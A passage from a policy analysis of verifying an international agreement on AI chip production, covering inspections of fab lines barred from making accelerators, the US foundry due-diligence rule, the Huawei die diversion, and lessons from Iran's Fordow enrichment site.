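Chip size is therefore good evidence of whether a fab is making today's biggest accelerators, but much weaker evidence if a cheat is willing to redesign them. A redesign would delay the cheat, though, because an advanced chip usually takes years to develop.

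### How many accelerators a small diversion would yield

Inspectors could also estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. This would put an upper bound on cheating, but a high one.

Take a line that processes 20,000 wafers a month, about 60 percent of what Epoch AI's figures imply the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025. The number of whole dies on a round wafer is roughly:

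N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by A, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 62 dies of 830 square millimetres.

Assume that 65 percent of the dies work, and that each accelerator needs two, as Nvidia's Blackwell does. Manufacturers keep their yields secret, so the 65 percent is only a plausible guess. The line could then make:

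20,000 × 62 × 0.65 ÷ 2 = 403,000 accelerators a month

If the fab's owner diverted 5 percent of its wafers, they would yield about 20,000 accelerators a month, or 240,000 a year. Even one month's diverted output would far exceed the 16-H100 threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

The owner of a barred line might record those 1,000 wafers as phone processors. The wafer count would balance, but a wafer holds around 640 phone processors, so the owner would have to explain why some 640,000 of them had never reached a customer. The obvious explanation would be that the dies were faulty.

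The owner of a designated fab could use the same excuse, hiding a 5 percent diversion by reporting a yield of 61.75 percent instead of 65. Yields can easily move by that much as engineers improve a process, so inspectors could not detect the diversion from the reported yield alone.

Test records would help inspectors. Manufacturers test the dies while they are still on the wafer and record which ones fail. Inspectors could retest a sample of the rejects and watch the fab destroy the rest. An owner who wanted to keep good dies would then have to replace them with ones that are really broken. But inspectors would need to trust the test equipment, since the owner could program it to fail a working die.

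### Opening carriers at random

Opening carriers at random looks more promising than checking any of these records. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to check that they contain required security features. The same inspection would also show which type of chip the fab is making.

The example line would start 800 carriers a month, each with 25 wafers. If 40 of the carriers held accelerators, inspectors would need to open fewer than 60 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That seems a tolerable burden for a fab.

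One carrier is much harder to catch. It would yield about 500 accelerators, and inspectors would have to open 760 of the month's 800 carriers to have the same 95 percent chance of finding it. If they opened only 60 a month and the owner cheated with one carrier every month, they would still have about a 60 percent chance of catching at least one within a year. By then the owner might have made about 6,000 accelerators.

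These odds assume that inspectors choose from every carrier in the building and recognise what they find. An owner could keep some carriers off the list. But a wafer has to return to the lithography machines repeatedly over several weeks, so cameras at those machines could record each carrier that arrived. The owner would then have to hide the wafers from the cameras many times, not just during a visit.

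Wafers also have few recognisable features before the machines have built much of the circuit, so inspectors might need to mark a carrier and come back to it later.

### Memory and packaging

HBM is easier to track than dies because only three companies make it. A packaging plant that received 8,000 stacks and shipped finished products containing 7,000 would have to account for the other 1,000. Inspectors could compare these counts without learning anything about the processor's design.

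But some accelerators don't use HBM. The American company Cerebras, for example, puts memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. An agreement that relied heavily on HBM would encourage designers to copy this approach, even if it made their chips worse for some kinds of work.

Checks at the packaging stage also come late. Bare dies can be stored for years, so a cheater could stockpile them during an agreement and package them after it ended. Inspectors at packaging plants would see nothing suspicious until then.

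### The US foundry due diligence rule

A rule that BIS issued in January 2025 is the closest existing rule to a check on what a fab makes. It applies to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and to the firms that package those chips. When they export an advanced logic chip, they must presume it is a restricted data-centre chip unless someone credible vouches for it.

The presumption covers logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced process, and any chip with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern processes use. The 2025 text gave three ways to overcome the presumption.

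| Who vouches for the chip | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The designer | BIS has approved the company, or the company is "authorised" because of where it is based and lets the foundry report on it to BIS |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package is below the transistor limit |
| A packaging company | BIS has approved the company, which attests that the package is below the limit |

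The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For a package without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits.

The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple, Intel and Tesla, and the list of packaging companies had 24. Designers based in Taiwan or in certain countries that BIS considers low-risk could be authorised without prior approval if they had no parent company in China or another embargoed country. Every quarter, foundries must report on the restricted chips they make for authorised designers and answer questions about those customers, such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination.

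BIS chose process generation and transistor count because companies can verify them. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can get the transistor count of the finished package from the packager. Every chip at a barred line would use an advanced process, so of the two, only the transistor count would help inspectors there.

The presumption would be more useful to a chip agreement than the exact numbers. If inspectors had to prove that a suspicious die was an accelerator, the owner could delay them by withholding the design. If every package above a certain size were presumed to be an accelerator until the owner showed otherwise, the owner would have a reason to disclose the design. Intel would probably have to disclose the design of each new server processor.

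The BIS rule's exemptions would work badly in a treaty. BIS lets Nvidia vouch for its own chips because the US government has vetted Nvidia and can punish it. China would be unlikely to accept Nvidia's word about a barred production line in Arizona, and Washington would not accept Huawei's word about one in Shanghai. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to check many of the chips that the American rule exempts on trust.

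### Whether the rule is still in force

The rule has been in force, but for much of that time people disagreed about whether it required anything. It set out which chips to treat as restricted, while the worldwide licence requirement for those chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 it would not enforce.

In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this decision had left the foundry rule without a licence requirement to enforce. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote the next month that the legal position was ambiguous, but that as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) says the rule "remains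 in effect".

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, rewrote parts of the system. It formally rescinded the worldwide requirement and set licence requirements by country, adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there might be diverted. The presumption about advanced chips remains. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), designers that are neither approved nor authorised now have fewer ways to overcome it, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. For some of them, a packager's transistor count may no longer be enough to overcome the presumption.

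Authorised status is also becoming temporary. After 31 December 2026, a designer can hold it only for 180 days after applying for full approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that deadline from 13 April. BIS is relying more and more on vetting the companies, which suggests it doesn't think measuring the chips is enough.

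### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

BIS wrote the rule after Huawei obtained a large number of AI dies from TSMC, despite US export controls that had forbidden TSMC to supply them since 2020. Moolenaar's letter says Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products, then passed them to Huawei. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

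Estimates of the number of dies differ. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which government officials put the number at more than 2 million. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives more than 2.9 million. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses one of these dies and the newer 910C uses two, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs.

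TSMC must have processed tens of thousands of wafers to make the chips. Yet the $500 million order, big enough to supply a country's leading AI chipmaker, was well under 1 percent of TSMC's revenue over those two years.

Nobody caught this at the fab. The Canadian research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC when it took apart a finished 910B in 2024. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo. Claims Journal (2025) carried a Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The largest comparable penalty it mentions is $300 million, imposed on Seagate in 2023 for shipping hard drives to Huawei.

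Huawei kept using the dies long after TSMC stopped making them. SemiAnalysis calls them a "die bank" that supplied Huawei through 2024 and 2025 while its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, struggled to increase production. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including some with SMIC's dies. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights was still finding TSMC's dies in the 910C a year after the first discovery, along with older HBM and other parts from Samsung and SK Hynix.

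The case weakens the argument for relying on fabs to police themselves. TSMC had the masks, the wafers and a customer relationship, yet it still shipped millions of dies. The chip Sophgo ordered also closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC itself had made for Huawei before the ban.

But the case doesn't show that inspectors would have failed. TSMC mainly needed to know who the customer was, and Sophgo could lie about that. At a barred line, the die would be illegal whoever had ordered it. An inspector with a picture of the Ascend 910 and the right to look at Sophgo's wafers would have had a good chance of noticing that the dies looked alike.

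The discovery also supports checking finished chips. A teardown can identify the manufacturer from the die, and in this case it corrected earlier reports that SMIC had made the 910B. Teardowns would be less useful for telling one TSMC fab from another, because the company tries to make each process work the same way at every fab. They also require a finished chip, and inspectors may not get one until the cheater has made many more.

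### Access and trade secrets

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats fabs mainly as a place to start tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart think tracking them from there is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because so few companies can make the chips. They also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking claims about chip production.

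Whistleblowers might be less useful in a fab than in an AI company. Machines move wafers in closed carriers, and a technician may know a product only by its code. The engineers who prepare masks and investigate faulty dies would know more, so inspectors should interview them first.

Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they survey need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This favours fab inspections, since inspectors need no new technology to open a carrier and look at a wafer. However, Scher and Thiergart expect such access to be politically difficult.

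An inspector who could identify every chip would also see information that competitors would pay for. TSMC's yields reveal how well its newest processes work, and the wafers carry designs that hundreds of customers have paid it to keep secret. A Chinese inspector observing an Apple production run, or an American one at SMIC, would alarm both the company and its government.

Wasil and colleagues suggest showing inspectors only what they need for the check. At a line barred from making AI chips, a sealed instrument could photograph a wafer, measure the dies, compare them with known accelerators and display only "clear" or "examine further". Nuclear arms control researchers have developed similar devices that check warheads without revealing the warheads' design. Both sides would have to trust the instrument, and a cheat who obtained one could test disguised chip designs on it until a design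 passed.

### A trial inspection at a working fab

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether outsiders can tell which chips a leading-edge fab is making, so the disagreement rests on guesses. TSMC's first Arizona fab would be a good place to run such a test, because it has made both Apple's phone processors and Nvidia's Blackwell dies on the same family of processes.

Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team plans ways to cheat and another tries to catch it. In Arizona, the cheating team could put false labels on a few carriers of Blackwell wafers and mix them with phone processors. The inspectors would not know how many carriers, if any, were falsely labeled. They would start with only a ruler and the total wafer count, then get the sealed instrument, the test records and finally the design files.

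The organisers should record how often inspectors found the false carriers at each level of access, how often they wrongly flagged lawful chips, and how much production the fab lost. They should also ask TSMC's engineers afterwards what the inspectors could have learned about its processes. A harder round would use accelerators split into small dies, since inspectors could probably identify Blackwell just by measuring its large dies.

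If inspectors could find most of the false carriers without opening design files, the case for letting barred lines keep running would be much stronger. If they needed the files, the parties would have to either expose their companies' secrets or tolerate some hidden production. If inspectors failed even with the files, rival governments couldn't be very confident that the barred lines weren't making accelerators unless those lines were closed.

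## Would a converted site stay converted?

Inspectors could see clearly what was happening at Fordow, but Iran still resumed enriching uranium there and even asked the IAEA to watch. A government that abandons a limit openly doesn't need to deceive inspectors, so a conversion is worth more if it is slow to reverse.

### Fordow from 2016 to 2019

By 16 January 2016, Iran had stopped enriching at Fordow and removed all nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016). It had stripped one wing and left six cascades in the other, two of them spinning. Iran had another year to finish moving the surplus equipment to storage at Natanz. On 15 January 2017, a day before the deadline, the IAEA verified that it had done so (IAEA, 2017).

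Iran could reverse all of this with parts it still owned. At other sites, it accepted changes that were harder to reverse. At the Arak reactor, it removed the core vessel and filled its openings with concrete. In one cascade at the Natanz pilot plant, it removed the rotors and electrical systems and injected epoxy resin into the pipes.

The epoxy seems to have delayed reuse. By February 2020 Iran was enriching in five of the pilot plant's six original lines, but the sixth, which had epoxy in its pipes, was still out of use. It was running again by May 2025. Spare parts can also undo this kind of damage. Albright and Stricker (2019), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis*, recall Salehi's statement that Iran had bought a spare set of tubes for the Arak vessel while still negotiating the deal.

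The rest of Fordow's conversion went slowly. Russia's TVEL began modifying the two isotope cascades in 2017 to produce xenon and tellurium for medicine, but had not finished by November 2019. Iran was then using 11 centrifuges for its own isotope experiments. In August 2019 Salehi inaugurated construction of a separate isotope centre at the site to study methods such as distillation, according to ISNA's *Fordow nuclear site one of most active nuclear sites of Iran* (2019).

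In *Conversion of Fordow* (July 2019), Albright, Burkhard and colleagues concluded that Iran had converted little beyond the required isotope work, and reported that it was expanding its ability to build centrifuges in the surface support area, a few kilometres from the tunnels. The Jerusalem Post quoted the report's warning that Iran could quickly reassemble underground everything it needed to enrich to weapons grade.

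Annex I let two cascades spin until the isotope cascades were ready. Because the isotope cascades were never ready, the other two spun empty for almost four years, and they were the first ones Iran used when it resumed enrichment.

By then the United States had left the deal. President Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May 2018 and brought back US sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran kept uranium out of Fordow for another 18 months. From May 2019 it gave up its commitments in steps, passing the limit on its uranium stock on 1 July and the 3.67 percent enrichment limit a week later. In September it dropped the limits on centrifuge research. The fourth step was to bring uranium back into Fordow.

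The United States was still waiving sanctions on foreign companies that worked at Fordow. It renewed that waiver and others on 31 October 2019, six days before uranium arrived at the site. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces New Nuclear Violation* quotes the State Department as saying that the renewals were partly meant to stop Iran "reconstituting sites for proliferation-sensitive purposes".

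### The return to enrichment

On 5 November 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would resume enrichment at Fordow. Iran wrote to the IAEA the same day to ask that inspectors be at the plant on 6 November. According to the IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019), the inspectors verified that Iran had brought a cylinder of natural uranium hexafluoride from Natanz and connected it to the two spinning cascades. Iran's atomic energy organisation, the AEOI (2019), gave the quantity as 2,000 kilograms.

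Operators first run the gas through the machines without collecting any product, so that the inner surfaces stop reacting with it. This step, called passivation, took about three days. Enrichment began on 9 November, four days after the letter.

The remaining equipment returned to use in stages. An IAEA report reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020) gives the dates for the six cascades.

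| Equipment at Fordow | Condition under the deal | Enriching again | Time since Iran's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cascades | Spinning without uranium | 9 November 2019 | 4 days |
| Two cascades | Installed but idle | 25 November 2019 | 20 days |
| Two cascades | Cut off from the uranium feed, for isotopes | 22 January 2020 | 78 days |
| Stripped wing | No centrifuges, pipework or mounting blocks | Between May 2024 and May 2025 | More than four years |

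The more Iran had altered a piece of equipment, the later it came back. But both engineering and politics affected these dates. Iran was announcing a new step about every 60 days, and its spokesman had first said that only 696 centrifuges would enrich uranium while the other 348 stayed on isotopes. Reconnecting the isotope cascades probably took less than 11 weeks.

Inspectors could still visit Fordow daily during these months, so everyone knew what Iran was doing. This helped show that Iran was not secretly rushing to build a bomb, but it did not stop the enrichment.

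### Why TVEL stopped work

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo responded on 18 November by announcing that the Fordow waiver would end on 15 December, after which a foreign company working at Fordow would risk US penalties. He said the right amount of enrichment for Iran was "zero" (Pompeo, 2019, *Secretary Michael R. Pompeo Remarks to the Press (Excerpts)*).

TVEL suspended its project in early December, before the waiver ran out, because uranium traces from the enriching cascades would have spoiled the medical isotopes. According to World Nuclear News, TVEL said Iran would have to stop and dismantle those cascades and thoroughly clean the hall before work could resume. The contamination was probably not the only reason, since Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Moscow was also studying the possible consequences of the American measures.

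Iran could not enrich at Fordow without losing its isotope plant, which in principle was a good feature of the conversion. But the plant had not yet produced anything for sale, so Iran gave up very little. The phone processors from a line barred from making AI accelerators would be worth billions of dollars, but the owner could keep making them while also making accelerators, because the accelerators wouldn't spoil them.

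### How much the old centrifuges could produce

Albright and Stricker assume that an IR-1 performs about 0.9 SWU a year. The 696 machines that Iran first assigned to enrichment would together have performed:

696 × 0.9 = 626 SWU a year

A weapon's worth of uranium takes about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium, so these machines would have needed:

5,000 ÷ 626 = 8.0 years

Running all 1,044 centrifuges would have cut this to 5.3 years. Iran also had Natanz, so it never needed Fordow to do the job alone. But restarting Fordow added little to the country's total capacity. By Albright and Stricker's estimates, Iran's enrichment capacity rose from 4,554 to 6,190 SWU a year in the autumn of 2019, and Fordow's first two cascades supplied less than a fifth of the increase. The rest came from more advanced centrifuges at Natanz.

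The Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran's Retaliatory Moves* therefore judged that the restart posed no near-term threat by itself, and treated the plant's protected location as the greater concern.

The time a returning site needs has two parts:

T = S + Q / R

S is the time needed to switch back, Q is the amount of work needed to do what the limit was meant to prevent, and R is the rate at which the site can do that work. At Fordow in 2019, S was four days and Q/R was eight years. The low R protected the other parties, but Iran's stockpile slowly grew and later removed much of that protection by reducing Q. Enriching uranium from 60 percent to weapons grade takes only about 62 SWU per weapon. Fordow's 1,044 old centrifuges together perform about 940 SWU a year, so they could in theory do that work in 24 days if Iran adapted their pipework.

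### From 4.5 to 60 percent

Iran enriched only to 4.5 percent at Fordow in 2019 and 2020. On 4 January 2021 it began feeding uranium at 4.1 percent into the six cascades to raise it to 20 percent. It had joined the cascades into three pairs, reversing one of the deal's modifications. World Nuclear News' *IAEA confined to 'piecemeal' updates from Iran, says Grossi* reported that IAEA inspectors were present to remove their seal from the feed cylinder. IRNA's *20% Uranium Enrichment Started in Fordow Facility* (2021) reported that Iran's spokesman said the work took 12 hours, though he may not have counted the preparation.

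Four weeks later Iran told the IAEA that it would add two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Albright and Stricker estimate that an IR-6 does almost seven times the enrichment work of an IR-1. Iran put the new cascades in the wing that had kept its old centrifuges, where there was room because the deal had removed two cascades.

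In July 2022 one of Fordow's two IR-6 cascades, with 166 machines, began operating with modified pipework that lets Iran change enrichment levels more easily. Reuters' *Iran escalates enrichment with adaptable machines at Fordow, IAEA reports* said that Iran planned to use it to enrich uranium to 20 percent. That November Iran connected the two cascades and began enriching to 60 percent. The IAEA received Iran's letter about the plan on 19 November and had verified the 60 percent enrichment by 22 November.

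At that point the stripped wing had "remained dismantled" since January 2016, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Iran had just begun putting back the mounting blocks the centrifuges stand on. Eighteen months later it still had no new cascades running in the wing, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024). Iran may have been in no hurry, so the delay is only a rough measure of how hard the wing was to rebuild.

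The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, gives the last detailed count before the war.

| Part of Fordow | Centrifuges, 28 May 2025 | Uranium fed in | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing that kept centrifuges | Up to 1,044 IR-1 | 5 percent | 20 percent |
| Wing that kept centrifuges | Up to 350 IR-6 | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Stripped wing | Up to 870 IR-6 | Natural | 5 percent |

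In December 2024 Iran started feeding the 60 percent cascades with uranium enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent, which raised their output to more than 34 kilograms of uranium a month. That contained about 20 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the 25 kilograms in the IAEA's significant quantity. By mid-May 2025 Fordow had made roughly 290 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, equal to about 70 percent of Iran's stockpile at that level.

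Inspectors last visited the site on 10 June 2025. On 12 June Iran wrote that it intended to replace the old IR-1s with IR-6s, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued that September. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, before the IAEA had learned more about the plan.

If an IR-6 in a cascade performs about 6.1 SWU a year, as Albright and Stricker guessed before anyone had good data, Fordow's capacity in May 2025 was about 8,400 SWU a year. That is 13 times the capacity of the 696 machines, and enough to cut the eight years to about seven months. Nearly nine-tenths of that capacity came from centrifuges Iran installed after the deal broke down. So removing every IR-1 in 2016 would have changed Fordow's capacity in 2025 very little. Iran mainly benefited from keeping the protected halls and the ability to make better centrifuges.

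### How long a barred line would need

For a barred line, S is much longer than four days. The owner would have to obtain masks, process the wafers and package the dies. An advanced chip might have 80 masked layers, and fabs commonly take a day to a day and a half per layer, so processing the wafers would take 80 to 120 days, or 11 to 17 weeks. Epoch AI estimates another eight weeks from packaging to shipment.

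The other steps are harder to estimate because chipmakers rarely publish their schedules. A mask maker could probably deliver within two to six weeks enough plates to start production. If the accelerator was designed for a different process, engineers would have to redo its physical layout, since each process has its own transistors and rules for wire spacing. They would also need new versions of standard circuit blocks, such as the connections to memory.

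| Step | Design already suits the line | Design must be adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Redo and check the layout | None | 9–15 months |
| Make masks | 2–6 weeks | 2–6 weeks |
| Process wafers | 11–17 weeks | 11–17 weeks |
| Package, test and ship | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Correct faults and repeat some steps | Probably none | Up to 5 months |
| Total | 5–7 months | 14–27 months |

The shorter total would apply to many barred lines, because an accelerator designed for TSMC's 3-nanometre lines in Tainan should also suit a barred 3-nanometre line in Arizona. The longer total would apply if, for example, Intel wanted to make an Nvidia design on its 18A process.

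Masks account for only two to six weeks of either total, so a ban on accelerator masks at barred lines would help inspectors far more than it would delay an owner who had openly left the agreement. Most of the delay comes from wafer processing, which takes months with or without an agreement.

After the switch, though, a barred line would be far more productive than Fordow was. The line of 20,000 wafers a month used earlier to estimate diversion could make about 403,000 accelerators a month if it had enough memory and packaging. Suppose the other parties' main fear was a cluster of 100,000 new accelerators. Q/R would then be about a week:

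Fordow in 2019: 4 days + 8 years
Barred line: 5–7 months + 1 week

Fordow could return to enrichment quickly, but it then achieved little for years. A fab line barred from making AI chips would produce nothing for months after switching to them, then produce enough for a large cluster almost at once. Other governments would have to respond during those months, because they would have very little time left once the chips began to ship.

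A stockpile would shorten the wait for chips, as it did for uranium. An owner with finished accelerator dies in storage would need only the eight weeks for packaging and shipping. Huawei's use of stored TSMC dies shows that a company can rely on such a stock for years. Partly processed wafers would save less time but might be easier to hide among unfinished phone processors.

### Lines that changed process or left the leading edge

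Chipmakers often change what their production lines make. In 2024 TSMC told investors that it was converting some of its 5-nanometre capacity to 3 nanometres, which was possible because the two generations share much of their equipment. TSMC's first Arizona fab produced its first Blackwell wafer about nine months after it began mass-producing Apple's chips, though it could probably have switched faster in an emergency.

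SMIC is a closer parallel to a line under restrictions. Analysts first identified its 7-nanometre-class process in 2022, in a simple chip for mining cryptocurrency. A Huawei phone processor followed in 2023, and SMIC has since made Huawei's AI dies on the same class of process. The phone chip gave SMIC's engineers practice on a large, complicated design. Engineers on a barred line would get the same practice every day, which would lead to the good yields that make R high.

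Companies that give up leading-edge chipmaking altogether seem not to return to it. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in August 2018, although it had begun installing the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the newest processes use. Its customer AMD moved its 7-nanometre products to TSMC. GlobalFoundries continued making older kinds of chips at its factory in New York State and has not returned to the leading edge.

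GlobalFoundries was free to return to the leading edge, but it would have had to rebuild its research team, develop the several generations of process it had missed and win back customers who had gone elsewhere. A treaty could create the same obstacles by pushing barred lines off the leading edge, but this would sacrifice the advanced phone and computer chips that the designated-fab rule is meant to protect. Under that rule, a barred line would keep running at the leading edge, so it would be more like Fordow's spinning cascades than like GlobalFoundries' abandoned process.

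A barred line would be more dangerous than Fordow in one important way. Fordow's centrifuges were ageing first-generation machines until the deal broke down, whereas the sample agreement set out earlier would let the owner of a barred line keep renewing its equipment for 15 years. R would therefore grow for as long as everyone complied.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's standard

The Chemical Weapons Convention made destruction the default for factories that had produced nerve agents or mustard gas. A state could convert a plant to peaceful work only in "exceptional cases of compelling need", and the convention's members had to approve each request.

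Article V requires a converted plant to be "not more capable of being reconverted into a chemical weapons production facility" than any other plant in peaceful use that doesn't handle the most dangerous agents. The owner has to destroy specialised equipment and remove the special features of the buildings. It may not use the plant to make or process those agents or any chemical on a second list of risky ones. Inspectors may enter at any time for ten years after the conversion. After that, the convention's executive council decides what checks should continue.

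States declared 97 production plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. The converted plants have a better record than Fordow, but their owners had agreed to give up chemical weapons permanently, whereas Iran expected to enrich freely once the nuclear deal's limits ended.

Fordow would have failed this test because it had 1,044 centrifuges, some of them already spinning, which an ordinary physics laboratory doesn't have. The stripped wing came closer to passing, but it was still a hardened hall built for centrifuge cascades.

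If barred lines were compared with other leading-edge fabs, they would all pass the convention's test without their owners changing anything, since every leading-edge fab can make accelerators. But they would all fail if the comparison was with chip factories in general, most of which make older kinds of chips. The test works for chemical plants because most of them can't easily make sarin. Chip negotiators would do better to set the minimum number of months it must take to return a line to making accelerators, and test each line against that.

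### Did the rule fail, or the bargain behind it?

The timing supports people who blame the American withdrawal. Iran kept uranium out of Fordow for as long as the United States kept its part of the deal, and for 18 months afterwards. The Arms Control Association (2024) notes that Iran's first breaches mostly resumed activities that the deal had rolled back. In January 2021, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran's measures were "fully reversible upon FULL compliance by ALL" (quoted in The Iran Primer, 2021). Nobody tested the offer, because President-elect Joe Biden wanted Iran to comply first.

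Albright and Stricker blame the deal's design, arguing that Iran had "retained its enrichment plant at Fordow" through four years of the deal. Four months before Iran resumed enrichment there, when the conversion still had no firm deadline, Albright and colleagues had warned of a quick return. On this view, Iran kept Fordow ready as leverage, and a rule meant to last 15 years lasted less than four because it was so easy to break.

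Iran wanted to resume enrichment at Fordow because the bargain had been broken, and the equipment left in place let it do so in four days. Iran would probably have retaliated somewhere even if Fordow had been empty. It was already exceeding its limits at Natanz, using centrifuges taken out of monitored storage. But an empty Fordow would have given Iran a weaker threat in November 2019 and the other parties more time to negotiate before enrichment resumed under the mountain.

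Supporters of the deal can fairly reply that Iran had called closing Fordow out of the question, so the realistic choice was between this conversion and no agreement, and the conversion lasted nearly four years. That is a good defence of the 2015 deal, but a weaker reason to copy its terms for chips, because R was small enough at Fordow to make a fast return tolerable and would not be for chips.

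### What would slow a return

Controls on memory and packaging offer the most delay for the least disruption. A company with a barred line and no access to HBM or advanced packaging could make dies but not finished accelerators of the usual kind. If the parties kept accelerator packaging at a few declared plants, preferably outside the control of the companies and governments that held the barred lines, a country that left the agreement would have to build its own packaging plant. But China would be reluctant to depend on packaging in Taiwan or the United States, and the United States would be reluctant to depend on packaging in China. Each would probably insist on a plant at home, in which case the arrangement would delay only smaller countries.

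The parties should also limit stocks of dies and HBM. The sample agreement bans accelerator wafers at the sites of barred lines but does not cover dies stored in a warehouse. Designated fabs could send finished dies straight to packaging plants, which could hold up to a few weeks' supply. A similar limit on HBM would leave a violator without the memory needed to package its dies.

Keeping barred lines on a different process could add the most time, but only if the owner waits until it announces its departure to adapt its design, which takes 9 to 15 months. An owner planning to leave could have engineers do that work beforehand on ordinary computers, away from any fab, which would cut the visible delay to the same five to seven months. It couldn't test the design on real wafers without breaking the rules, so some risk of a faulty first batch would remain.

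Dismantling also works. Fordow's stripped wing was the last part of the site to resume enrichment, even though Iran had kept the parts in storage. Removing the lithography machines from a line barred from making AI chips would delay a return to making them much longer than removing its masks would, but the line would stop making advanced chips of any kind.

Setting firm dates would take almost no effort. Iran kept two cascades spinning for years because the nuclear deal tied their shutdown to a Russian project with no deadline. A chip agreement should set a date by which each barred line must finish its last accelerator wafer and hand over or destroy its masks, whether or not the owner has found other customers.

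The agreement could also require notice of withdrawal. The 2015 deal had no withdrawal clause, and Iran gave inspectors one day's warning before uranium reached Fordow. The INF Treaty required six months' notice. For chips, twelve months' notice would cover the full time a barred line needs to resume making accelerators with a suitable design, provided the owner kept obeying the rules and admitting inspectors until the notice ran out. An owner could ignore that duty, but running accelerator wafers during the notice period would be a clear breach, months before any chips were ready to use.

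## Would production move to undeclared sites?

A notice period protects the other parties only if they know about every site, because a government that didn't want to give notice could make the forbidden product at an undeclared one. Iran built one enrichment plant in secret, has declared another that inspectors can't find, and is digging under a mountain that it won't let them enter.

### How Fordow came to light

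On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Iran had probably learned that the plant had been discovered. Four days later, President Obama announced that the United States, Britain and France had given the IAEA detailed evidence of a covert plant near Qom, which Iran had been building for several years (*Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009).

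IAEA inspectors first saw Fordow on 26 and 27 October. They found the mounting pads, pipes and electrical cabinets in place, but no centrifuges yet. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011. It said it had begun construction in the second half of 2007 so that it could keep enriching if Natanz were bombed. But satellite images showed building work from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the IAEA that design work had started in 2006.

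These dates mattered legally because in 2003 Iran had accepted a rule, known as modified Code 3.1, that a country must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran stopped applying the rule in March 2007 and went back to an older version, which requires notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Iran argued in its defence, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility*, that it could lawfully finish a plant and install every centrifuge before telling anyone. The IAEA held that the newer rule still applied.

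Foreign intelligence services discovered Fordow before it could enrich any uranium, which is encouraging. But nobody knows how many plants intelligence services have missed, and the IAEA said the discovery had reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared facilities.

The sample chip agreement has the same gap that Iran used. It requires each party to declare its leading-edge lines but sets no deadline, so a government could spend years building and equipping a fab before declaring it. The agreement should require a declaration when a company decides to build, before it orders any lithography machines.

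### The plant at Isfahan

Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day, and the inspectors have never seen it.

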